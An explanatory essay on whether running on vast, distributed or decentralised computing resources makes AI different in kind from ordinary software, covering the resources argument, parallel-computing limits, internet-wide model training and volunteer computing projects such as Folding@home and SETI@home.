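# Does running on vast, decentralised resources make an AI different in kind from ordinary software?

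## What is being claimed, and what would count against it?

Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on many machines at once and use far more computing power, memory and data than any person has. One argument is that a system with these resources can outperform any individual, so it must be superintelligent, or at least different in kind from ordinary software. The reply is that search engines and much other software also have vast resources and outperform any individual at what they do, yet hardly anyone takes them for minds. This matters for catastrophic risk because some arguments that AI threatens humanity start from the claim that it will be far more capable than people.

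A web search service and an AI chat assistant both run on many machines. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) described Google's search engine as clusters of more than 15,000 ordinary PCs, with different queries running on different processors. Google had also split the index, the stored record of which pages contain which words, so that many processors could work on a single query. Rutgers University's lecture notes on the same system, *Google cluster architecture*, put the index at hundreds of billions of pages and more than 100 million gigabytes. The company behind a chat assistant does something that looks similar from outside. It loads identical copies of one AI system onto many machines, and each copy answers different users. Both services fill data centres and do work that no person could do, so counting the machines will not show whether the two differ in kind.

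A more promising difference is how each system got its abilities. Ordinary software follows procedures that its programmers specified. For the index lookup, engineers wrote down how to consult each piece of the index and merge the results. The chat assistant depends on a language model. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns inputs into outputs, and a language model turns a stretch of text into a continuation. Nobody writes the parameters by hand. They come from training, a computation that adjusts them to improve the model's performance on data or tasks. Typically, the model predicts the next word of a text, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research project on the future of AI, draws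 the same contrast between systems that people build manually and systems that come from repeatedly modifying random ones towards desired behaviour. The boundary is not perfectly clear, because current search services also contain trained models, so the index lookup of 2003 is a better example of ordinary software.

Developers can also turn a model into an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and responding to their results. Unlike the index lookup, which stops after returning its list of pages, a coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again.

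### Distributed and decentralised

People who make the resources argument often describe the resources as "decentralised", which is usually misleading. A distributed system is a program whose parts run on several connected machines, whoever controls them. The computer scientist Maarten van Steen adds in *Distributed Systems* (2012) that the machines appear to their users as "a single coherent system", so it seems natural to compare thousands of them with one person. A decentralised system is a distributed system that no single machine or operator controls. The standard example, which *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* (2023) also uses, is a peer-to-peer network, where devices share resources without a central server.

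A data centre is distributed but not decentralised. It may hold a hundred thousand processors, but one operator decides what they run and can switch them off. Wide geographical spread does not make a system decentralised either. The internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, runs on machines all over the world, yet *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) points out that a single organisation administers it.

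Computer science has no universally accepted definition of "decentralised", according to *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026). The paper's main example of differing usage is federated learning, in which many devices each train a model on their own data and send the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Lecture slides from Marquette University class this as decentralised because the processes and resources are necessarily spread over many computers. Szeląg and colleagues observe, however, that every device depends on the one server, so the communication network is a star with a single centre.

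Their remedy is to ask what is decentralised, and with respect to what. SETI@home, a project that searched radio-telescope signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, shows why the second half of that question matters. *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* (2001) reports that three million individual computers had by then contributed the equivalent of 60,000 years of work by one PC. Volunteers owned the machines but the project decided what they computed, so ownership was decentralised while authority over the task was not. This distinction matters a great deal for who can stop the calculation, but it may matter little for the question of intelligence, because a calculation gives the same answer whoever owns the processors.

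### The resources argument

"Resources" covers computation, memory, data, network capacity and running copies. With that in place, the resources argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has far more resources than any person.
2. The system can outperform any individual person.
3. Anything that has far more resources than any person, and can outperform any individual person, is superintelligent or different in kind from ordinary software.
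4. Therefore the system is superintelligent or different in kind from ordinary software.

There is no standard text for this claim or for the objection to it below. Both are reconstructions that draw on related debates, some of them decades old.

The hope that networked computing would yield intelligence is much older than today's chat assistants. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. One was that large computer networks "and their associated users" might "wake up". Including users weakens the claim, because a network that includes millions of people already contains a great deal of intelligence. Vinge also doubted that more of the same computation is enough for the most important kind of superintelligence. He called a human-equivalent mind running a million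 times faster only "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

*We Are the Web*, an essay that KurzweilAI.net carried in January 2006, came closer to the pure form of the argument. It said that the Web had a quintillion transistors in total, was more complex than a biological brain, and had passed the processing threshold for potential intelligence calculated by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. For this reason, the essay reported, some AI researchers had switched their bets to the Net as the computer "most likely to think first". This reasoning goes almost directly from the amount of hardware to the prospect of thought.

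*Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* had already argued that vast computing power does not by itself make a system intelligent. It noted estimates that the computing power reachable over the internet exceeded that of a human brain, but called raw power only "one requirement for intelligent systems", and an overrated one. As evidence, it pointed out that supercomputers of the time matched a fly's nervous system in computational power, and researchers had reconstructions of that nervous system to work from, but nobody had software that could recognise objects or control flight as a fly does. The essay argued that the main limits were software and data, particularly the common-sense knowledge that people rarely write down.

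### The ordinary-software objection

The fly shows that a machine can have the hardware and lack the performance. The ordinary-software objection goes further, with a case that has both:

1. A web search service has far more resources than any person.
2. A web search service can outperform any individual person.
3. A web search service is ordinary software, and it is not superintelligent.
4. Therefore a thing can have far more resources than any person, and outperform any individual, without being superintelligent or different in kind from ordinary software.

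Philosophers say that an argument "proves too much" when the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. The false result shows that the reasoning has a faulty step, even if nobody has found it yet. AI Impacts raises this objection to a different argument, which holds that AI will have very large impacts, that large impacts raise the chance of large risks, and that AI is therefore an existential risk. The continued production of electricity also has very large impacts, so the same reasoning would make it an existential risk too, yet nobody concludes that electricity producers threaten human existence.

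The closest published argument to the ordinary-software objection is on the same list, though it concerns control and not intelligence. It responds to the argument that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, that people will therefore hand most decisions to them, and that humanity will lose control of its future. AI Impacts records the reply that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. (A similar reply cites companies, which are also more competent than individuals.) Turning this into an objection about intelligence takes an extra step, and one version could be right and the other wrong.

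Someone who wants to keep the resources argument could accept the result and call the search service superintelligent. That saves only half of the conclusion, because if ordinary software is already superintelligent, superintelligence cannot be what sets AI apart. They could instead add a condition, for instance that the resources must run a trained model or an agent. This may well be right, but the argument would then depend mainly on the added condition, not on the resources. The remaining option is to argue that a search service does not really outperform any individual, at least not in the sense that was meant.

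### Three senses of "outperforms"

That response has some merit. "Outperforms any individual" covers every person but doesn't specify the tasks, so it could mean that the system beats everyone at some task, at many tasks, or at nearly all tasks.

| The system outperforms every person at | Does the index lookup qualify? | Does superintelligence follow? |
|---|---|---|
| some task | Yes, at finding the pages that contain a given word | No |
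| many tasks | No, though a computer with many separate programs might | Unclear; it depends on which tasks, and on whether one ability covers them |
| nearly all intellectual tasks | No | Yes, on the usual definitions |

The claim is easy to prove if it only has to hold for some task. A person reading one page every second, without sleep, would need more than three thousand years to read a hundred billion pages, and the index described in the Rutgers notes is larger than that. But no one would call a system superintelligent just because it finds pages faster than people can. The statistician I. J. Good's classic definition from the 1960s, which Vinge quotes, covers every intellectual activity: an ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

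The easy claim is that there is some task the system does better than every person. The demanding claim, which would support superintelligence, is that the system does nearly every intellectual task better than every person. Evidence about a single task, however strong, cannot establish the demanding claim. The resources argument looks convincing when a reader commits the fallacy of equivocation by accepting the second premise in the easy sense and the third in the demanding sense.

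If we use the demanding sense throughout, the argument is valid, but it no longer depends on the resources. A system that surpasses everyone at nearly all intellectual tasks is superintelligent on Good's definition whether it runs on a million processors or one. The resources may explain how it came to perform so well, but the evidence for superintelligence is the performance itself. Testing a particular AI system on a wide range of tasks, including tasks its developers did not prepare it for, could therefore support the claim that it is superintelligent, and finding large areas where people still do better would refute that claim.

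The middle case, "many tasks", is difficult and probably where most of the real disagreement lies. An office computer with a calculator, a chess program and a search index outperforms its owner at several tasks, but it uses a separate tool for each. A single model that does equally well at law, programming and chemistry is different, even if the two lists of tasks are equally long, because it uses one set of trained parameters for all of them. Whether that breadth amounts to intelligence depends on what intelligence is. A common working definition of general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that ability comes in degrees.

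### What the objection would establish

If the ordinary-software objection succeeds, it shows only that resources are not sufficient for intelligence, even together with superhuman performance at some task.

The search engine objection leaves three possibilities open. AI systems might be intelligent for reasons unrelated to the size of the data centres they occupy. Vast resources might also be necessary for intelligence without being sufficient. Vinge similarly thought it probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from machines until their hardware was as powerful as a human brain. Finally, scale might change what a trained system can do. A search index with ten times as many pages is still a search index, but whether a model with ten times the training computation is merely a better version of the same thing is an empirical question, and the search engine example has no bearing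 on it.

### Intelligent, different in kind, dangerous

The dispute tends to conflate questions that can have different answers. Whether a system is intelligent depends on the range and quality of what it can do. Whether it is different in kind from ordinary software depends on whether it has some property that ordinary software lacks altogether, not just more of what ordinary software has. A small model that learned to read handwritten digits is not remotely superintelligent, but it already differs from ordinary software in one respect, because no programmer specified its procedure for telling a 3 from an 8.

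Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question. One argument on the AI Impacts list is that AI could speed up the development of harmful technologies and make them available to more people. This would not require superintelligence or a system with its own goals. Another is based on the difference in how people make these systems. The argument is that developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces, so powerful systems of this sort are more likely to have undesired consequences. AI Impacts gives two replies to this second argument. People have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding how they work, so the ignorance may not be so unusual. And even if it makes AI more dangerous than other technology, the harm need not be large enough to threaten humanity.

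## What does a program gain from running on many machines?

The most common gain from running a program on more machines is throughput, the amount of work that a system finishes in a given time. If one machine answers 50 questions a second, then 100 machines with identical copies of the program answer about 5,000, provided that no question depends on the answer to another. A company that doubles the machines behind its chat assistant this way can serve twice as many people, but each answer takes as long as before and is no better.

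Another gain is storage. The search engine in the last section needed many machines partly because its index was too big for one, and large AI models have the same problem. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Meta trained it on Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs), which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how Meta divided the work among 16,384 of them. In a run like this, engineers split the model across GPUs, which pass intermediate results to each other. The extra hardware therefore does more than serve additional users, because it holds a model too big for one GPU.

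### Why a thousand machines are not a thousand times faster

More machines can finish a task sooner if it is parallelisable, meaning that it can be cut into parts done at the same time, with little need for one part to wait for another. Searching a billion documents for a word is almost perfectly parallelisable, but long division is not, because each digit depends on the remainder from the digit before. A chat assistant falls in between. Its model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the earlier ones, so extra processors can speed up the arithmetic for each piece, but the model still has to produce the pieces in order.

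The computer engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) used this kind of dependence to argue against building computers out of many processors. He observed that "data management housekeeping" had taken up about 40% of the instructions in working programs for a decade, and that most of it had to happen in sequence. He thought a specialised system might halve that share but could hardly cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit any machine to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing, however many processors it had.

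Amdahl's paper contained no equations, but other engineers turned his point into what is now Amdahl's law. Suppose that a task takes one hour on one machine, and that a fraction p of the work is parallelisable. The rest, 1 − p, takes just as long however many machines there are. If n machines share the parallelisable work equally, they finish it in p/n hours. The whole task then takes (1 − p) + p/n hours, so the speed-up is

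S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

With 95% of the work parallelisable, ten machines are about 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred machines are 16.8 times as fast. A thousand machines give a speed-up of 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. The last 900 machines add less speed than the first ten. As n grows, p/n shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/0.05, so it can never exceed 20. Real systems usually do worse, because the formula leaves out the time that machines spend communicating.

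Two decades later, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs' serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The engineers measured 1,016 to 1,021. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) explains the gap by how people use bigger computers. They usually run a bigger problem in the same time, for example by simulating a fluid on a finer grid, rather than the same problem faster. The parallelisable part grows with the problem, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same.

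Gustafson therefore measured the serial share on the parallel system. If n machines take one hour and spend a fraction s of it on serial work, a single machine would need s + (1 − s)n hours for the same job. If s is 5% and n is 1,000, the speed-up is about 950.

19.6 and 950 can both be right because the 5% means something different in each case. In Amdahl's example it is 5% of the time one machine would take, while in Gustafson's it is 5% of the much shorter time a thousand machines take, or about 0.005% of the time on one machine. Putting that smaller figure into Amdahl's formula also gives 950. The formulas agree, and the dispute is about what people do with large computers.

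For AI, this means that scale helps most where a larger version of the problem is worth solving, as in training. Developers with ten times as many processors usually train a larger model or use more text, instead of training last year's model in a tenth of the time. But Gustafson's argument doesn't establish whether the larger model will be better, and Amdahl's limit still applies to a question whose steps must follow one another. Dividing a job among several agents doesn't remove that limit, and the agents also have to coordinate.

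### Spare copies and shared failures

Running several copies of a program also lets a service survive breakdowns. Suppose three copies each work 90% of the time and their failures are independent. The service stops only when all three are down at once, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. Over a year, downtime falls from about 36 days with one copy to under nine hours with three.

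This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and often they aren't. If all three copies are in one building whose power is off 1% of the time, availability is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.9%, and the service is down for about four days a year. Putting forty copies in the building would hardly help, because the power supply limits availability to 99%.

Shared code causes the same trouble, since an unusual input that crashes one copy will probably crash every copy that receives it. An operator who controls all the copies can also disable them with a single bad command. Identical copies of an AI model also have identical parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Running three copies therefore protects well against hardware failures, but asking all three the same question is a poor way to catch an error.

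When a job needs every machine to work, adding machines makes interruptions more frequent. In standard training, many copies of the model process different text, exchange their proposed adjustments after each step and wait for one another, so one failed GPU can stall the whole run. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. Spread over 16,384 GPUs, that is one interruption for every 5.8 years of work by a single GPU. The parts were fairly reliable, but there were so many of them that failures were still frequent. Engineers deal with this by saving the training state often, keeping spare machines ready and restarting automatically.

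### Keeping the copies in agreement

When data changes, every copy has to change with it. Suppose two copies of a bank's records both show £100 in an account and then lose contact with each other. Two people each try to withdraw £80, one through each copy. If both copies respond immediately, the bank pays out £160. If each copy waits to hear from the other, the balance stays correct, but nobody gets any money until the link is repaired. More generally, while the connection between copies is broken, a system cannot guarantee both that the copies agree and that every working copy keeps responding. Computer scientists call this the CAP theorem.

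A common compromise is to accept a change only when a majority of the copies confirm it. With three copies, any two majorities share at least one copy, so someone who later consults a majority will reach a copy with the latest change. The program is then available less often than if one working copy were enough. If the three copies fail independently and each works 90% of the time, at least two are running 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% for at least one. Every change also has to wait for messages to cross the network and come back.

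Training changes a model's parameters at every step, so a large part of the work of training on many machines is keeping the copies of those parameters in agreement. A chat assistant avoids much of this work because its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the copies remain identical.

### Could one machine do the same?

More throughput, more storage and fewer breakdowns do not obviously change what kind of thing a program is. One can go further and argue that distribution is only a matter of implementation. When a program runs on a thousand machines, each machine stores data, carries out steps on it, and exchanges messages with the others. A single machine with enough memory could hold all the data, carry out a step for the first machine, then a step for the second, and so on, and move the messages from one part of its memory to another. It would reach the same results.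 Gustafson's formula relies on this idea too, because it compares the parallel system with the time one processor would need for the same job. If the results are the same, any intelligence they show does not come from the number of machines.

Someone who thinks a mind depends on its physical organisation could reject the last step, but the resources argument is about performance, which is judged by results.

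A stronger worry is that no such machine exists. Engineers use many machines because they can't build one that is fast enough. The 54 days of Llama 3 training would have taken a single GPU about 2,400 years, even if the model had fitted in its memory, and a system that slow could not outperform people. So hardware matters enormously to performance, but through the total speed and memory it provides.

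One reply to the implementation argument is that real systems deal with a world that is spread out. A computer in Frankfurt cannot process pictures from a camera in Osaka until it receives them. In federated learning, data stays on separate devices partly to keep it private, and gathering it all on one machine would defeat that purpose. Even light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a distant computer, however fast, cannot brake a car as promptly as a small computer inside it.

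Network delays can change a program's result. If two people try to buy the last ticket for a concert, who gets it may depend on whose message arrives first. One machine could reproduce either order, but that would not show which one would have occurred on the real network.

When the machines belong to different people, control is divided, and each owner can refuse a request, alter the program or leave. Moving everything to a single machine would take that power away, even if every output stayed the same. As with SETI@home, divided control mainly affects who could stop the system.

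These replies show that distribution can be more than an engineering detail. They give little support to the resources argument, though, because email has all of these features and hardly anyone would say they make it a new kind of mind. Each mail server holds only its own users' messages, some messages arrive late or out of order, and thousands of organisations run their servers as they like.

### What it takes to train a model over the internet

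AI may not in fact be decentralised, since developers have preferred to put their processors close together to avoid slow transfers between them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, a full set of adjustments is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending it once over a link of 100 megabits per second takes 11,200 seconds, about 3.1 hours. According to Avraham and colleagues, a training step in a data centre can take less than a second, so machines that synchronised over this link after every step would spend nearly all their time waiting.

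*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a more extreme example. Training a 671-billion-parameter model in this simple way, over typical home upload speeds of 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

The main solution is to synchronise less often. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Each participant, ideally a group of closely connected processors, trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. The participants then combine the changes in their copies, use them to update a shared model, and start again from that model. If they synchronise every 500 steps instead of every step, they send one five-hundredth as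 much data.

In its developers' tests, DiLoCo lost only a little performance at that setting, according to Epoch AI. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a central facility to train an equally good model.

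DiLoCo performs a different calculation from ordinary training, because the copies of the model diverge between synchronisations. But one machine could do the same calculation by training each copy in turn and then combining them, so the difference doesn't undermine the implementation argument.

Developers can also make each message smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a variant of DiLoCo that divides the changes into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers. From each block, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes, rounded to 2 bits each. It stores the rest and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes are not simply lost. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds communicating.

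### How good are the resulting models?

Covenant-72B came from Templar, a network run by the company Covenant AI. The table compares it with earlier runs by two other companies, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, and with a model that Meta trained in the usual way. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, with four options per question, so random guessing gets about 25%. Lidin and colleagues produced the scores by testing all four models themselves.

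| Model | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Participants | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites, with 112 GPUs | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Templar, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open to anyone; at least 70 in total, about 17 per round | 67.1% |
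| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One company | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is a large improvement on the earlier internet-wide runs, one of which was no better than guessing on this test. It also matched Llama 2 with about half as much training text, although it scored lower on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 was also nearly three years old by then. In *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter about AI research, Clark judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

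"Open to anyone" also needs some qualification. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre GPUs, so this was not a network of home computers. An automated validator scored the contributions and chose up to 20 to use in each round. Although the processors had many owners, they all exchanged updates through storage provided by a single company, Cloudflare.

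The network's members disagreed about how decentralised it was. Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the project, in April 2026. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, reports that Covenant AI's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of holding centralised control. It also reports that other participants restarted the abandoned projects from public code, which is some evidence against the accusation.

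Another contender for the record is 0G Labs (2026), which claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections in July 2025. The claim comes from the company's own press release, which includes no test scores for the model, though the company promises to publish a retrained version with its benchmarks.

A smaller run came closer to the popular picture of many ordinary computers working together. In 2026, the company Pluralis trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Most of the 330 contributing machines had consumer GPUs, and contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each machine needed room for only one section of the model. Avraham and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, report that the run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional run. The model's prediction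 error stayed close to that of a model trained centrally.

This is good evidence for the implementation argument. The engineers were trying to make hundreds of unreliable machines behave like a single cluster, and the better they succeeded, the less difference the distribution made to the model. Control was not fully decentralised here either, because a single program, the Authorizer, controlled which machines could join. Pluralis has since tried a larger, 13-billion-parameter model. Its *What is Agora?* lists that September 2026 run as a systems test on just 62.4 billion tokens.

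Some later stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Many machines can share this work because the attempts are independent and can be made with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes how Nous Research further trained an existing model with 36 billion parameters over the open internet, though between machines in data centres. Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a centralised setting.

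### Where the most powerful AI is trained

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet-wide training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished later, did not narrow the gap much. A standard rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest internet-wide runs. Epoch AI also estimated that Templar's whole network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

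A single data centre building or campus can now draw more power than a large city. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A site also need not devote all its capacity to one training run.

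Epoch AI thinks internet-wide training is unlikely to catch up with frontier models this decade, though it could in principle. The largest internet-wide runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. The gap would close in around five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. The techniques can probably be scaled up, but people would have to supply enough processors. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's spare machines. At its peak, it could have done enough computation in 100 days to train a model of GPT-4's generation, which is well short of today's frontier. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent because its network has about $30 billion of equipment, roughly the price of a gigawatt data centre for AI. However, centralised capacity is also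 growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Using AI is more decentralised than training it. Covenant AI published its model's parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without asking permission. But the copies combine their machines' resources into one vast system only if they work on something together.

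The leading companies may eventually spread their training runs over greater distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community projects, because one company would still be using its own clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calls such a run "decentralized", even though one company would control every site. It sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

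## Which ordinary programs already outperform any person?

A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic. People take about eight minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers with pen and paper, and a calculator takes a fraction of a second. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who lists calculators among things already superhuman "in narrow domains". His other examples are chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar signals better than people do.

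A calculator runs on one small chip, so its advantage over people doesn't come from distribution or vast resources. That also means it isn't a full counterexample to the resources argument, which is about systems with far more resources than any person has. Several larger systems have resources on that scale.

### Proteins, radio signals and prime numbers

Folding@home simulates how proteins fold and move, which helps researchers understand diseases and look for drugs. When the project began in 2000, simulating the folding of even a small protein could take thousands of years on one computer. Researchers found ways to cut the problem into short, independent simulations and asked the public to run them at home. *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) puts the speed of a single processor core at about 20 nanoseconds of molecular motion per day. At that rate,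 simulating one millisecond would take about 137 years.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the volunteer computing project Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the network peaked at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second, using about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 billion years to do what the network could do in one second. The simulations revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins where a drug might bind.

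Folding@home claimed a higher figure, about 2.4 exaFLOPS, in an April 2020 tweet reproduced in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). The figures differ partly because Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part during a three-day window and assumed that each was fairly slow. The project's public figures used a longer window, which Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) gives as 50 days for an earlier announcement. Even the lower estimate was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer.

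Volunteers own the machines that run Folding@home and can switch them off at any time, but researchers decide what work to do and central servers hand it out. In April 2020 the network had more computing power than any supercomputer, but it still needed people to find work for it. Its capacity grew so quickly that researchers were "scrambling to create more simulations", according to TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses 2.4 Exaflops* (2020).

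SETI@home had a similar design. Each computer searched 107 seconds of radio data from a narrow band of frequencies for spikes, pulses and repeating patterns. A signal from a moving planet would seem to drift in frequency, so the program typically repeated the search at 123,000 possible drift rates. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI@home* that participation peaked at about a million active volunteers after the project launched in 1999. The number of active computers fell from 350,000 in 2006 to 140,000 in 2020, but the machines improved so much that their combined speed rose from 100 to 600 teraFLOPS (a teraFLOPS is a millionth of an exaFLOPS).

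SETI@home performed about 6 × 10²³ operations in total, slightly more than the rule-of-thumb figure of 5 × 10²³ for training Covenant-72B, the language model from the last section. The comparison is rough, because AI training generally uses less precise arithmetic. Still, the amount of computation can't explain why SETI@home produced a list of possible radio signals while the training produced a model that can answer exam questions on law and physics.

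SETI@home's software did far more arithmetic than any person could, but the project also relied on trained people to tell a plausible signal from interference. A companion paper with the same main title, *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025), describes how the software turned about 12 billion detections into 20 million candidate signals, ranked by how unlikely they were to be random noise. Experts then examined the top 1,000 or so by eye and chose roughly 200 for another look with a more sensitive telescope.

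The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) looks for prime numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1. The classic test for these numbers starts with 4, squares it, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2ᵖ − 1. It then repeats these steps on each result. For an odd prime p, 2ᵖ − 1 is prime exactly when the remainder is zero after p − 2 rounds. A person can do this by hand when p is small. If p is 5, the number is 31 and the remainders are 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime.

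In October 2024, GIMPS (2024) announced that a volunteer, Luke Durant, had found the largest known prime, 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1. It has 41,024,320 digits, so writing it down at one digit per second would take more than 15 months. Testing whether it is prime takes over 136 million rounds of calculation. GIMPS's website still listed it as the latest record in March 2026. GIMPS's *PrimeNet Activity Summary* (2026) reports an average speed of about 5,165 teraFLOPS over the 30 days to 3 January, from 23,673 active computers and 1,213 user accounts. That is more than eight times SETI@home's speed in 2020, with about a sixth as many computers.

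### Bitcoin and web search

Volunteer computing projects and the prime search both have a central organiser. Bitcoin, a digital currency whose users maintain a shared record of payments, is much more decentralised. Computers called miners compete to add the next batch of payments to the record. A miner combines the batch with an arbitrary number, puts the result through a fixed formula called a hash function, and wins if the output is below a target. Nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another. The winner receives bitcoin. Anyone with a suitable machine can take part, although many miners join pools whose organisers coordinate the guessing.

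Nobody has a complete list of the machines, but the target makes it possible to estimate their combined speed. If one guess in N succeeds on average, and somebody wins about every 600 seconds, the network must be making about N/600 guesses per second. In late 2025, N was about 6 × 10²³, so the network was making roughly 10²¹ guesses per second. A guess is not a floating-point operation, so this figure isn't comparable with Folding@home's, but no person could guess that fast.

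Extra machines do not let Bitcoin process more payments. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the target to keep wins around ten minutes apart. If the miners doubled their hardware, the software would make each guess half as likely to succeed, and the record would grow at the same pace as before. The extra computation would make the record harder to falsify, but it would not change what the program does.

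Each web search service has a single owner. To answer a query such as "protein folding", the program looks up the list of pages that contain each word, keeps the pages on both lists, and sorts them by a score. Google used 15,000 PCs in 2003, a small fraction of what it has now. In 2025, Google said that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, or about 160,000 every second.

### What the resources fail to predict

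The table below compares these systems with a person. "Learns from experience" means that earlier results improve later performance without a programmer rewriting the procedure. "Intermediate goals" are the smaller tasks a system chooses on the way to a larger one, as when someone planning a trip decides to renew their passport first.

| System | More resources than any person | Decentralised | Wide range of tasks | Learns from experience | Sets its own intermediate goals | Obtains its own resources |
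|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Folding@home | Yes | Ownership only | No | A little | A little | No |
| SETI@home | Yes | Ownership only | No | A little | No | No |
| Mersenne prime search | Yes | Ownership only | No | No | No | No |
| Bitcoin | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Web search, index lookup only | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
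| Web search with trained ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A person | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns do not predict the others. Bitcoin has vastly more hardware than a calculator, yet neither has a wide range of tasks, learns, or sets intermediate goals. Decentralisation makes no difference to those three abilities either. The Mersenne search runs on machines with many owners and the index lookup on machines with one, and both lack all three. A person has none of the advantages in the first two columns and all of the abilities in the rest. (This does not show that a small computer could match a person, because a brain may itself do a great deal of computation.)

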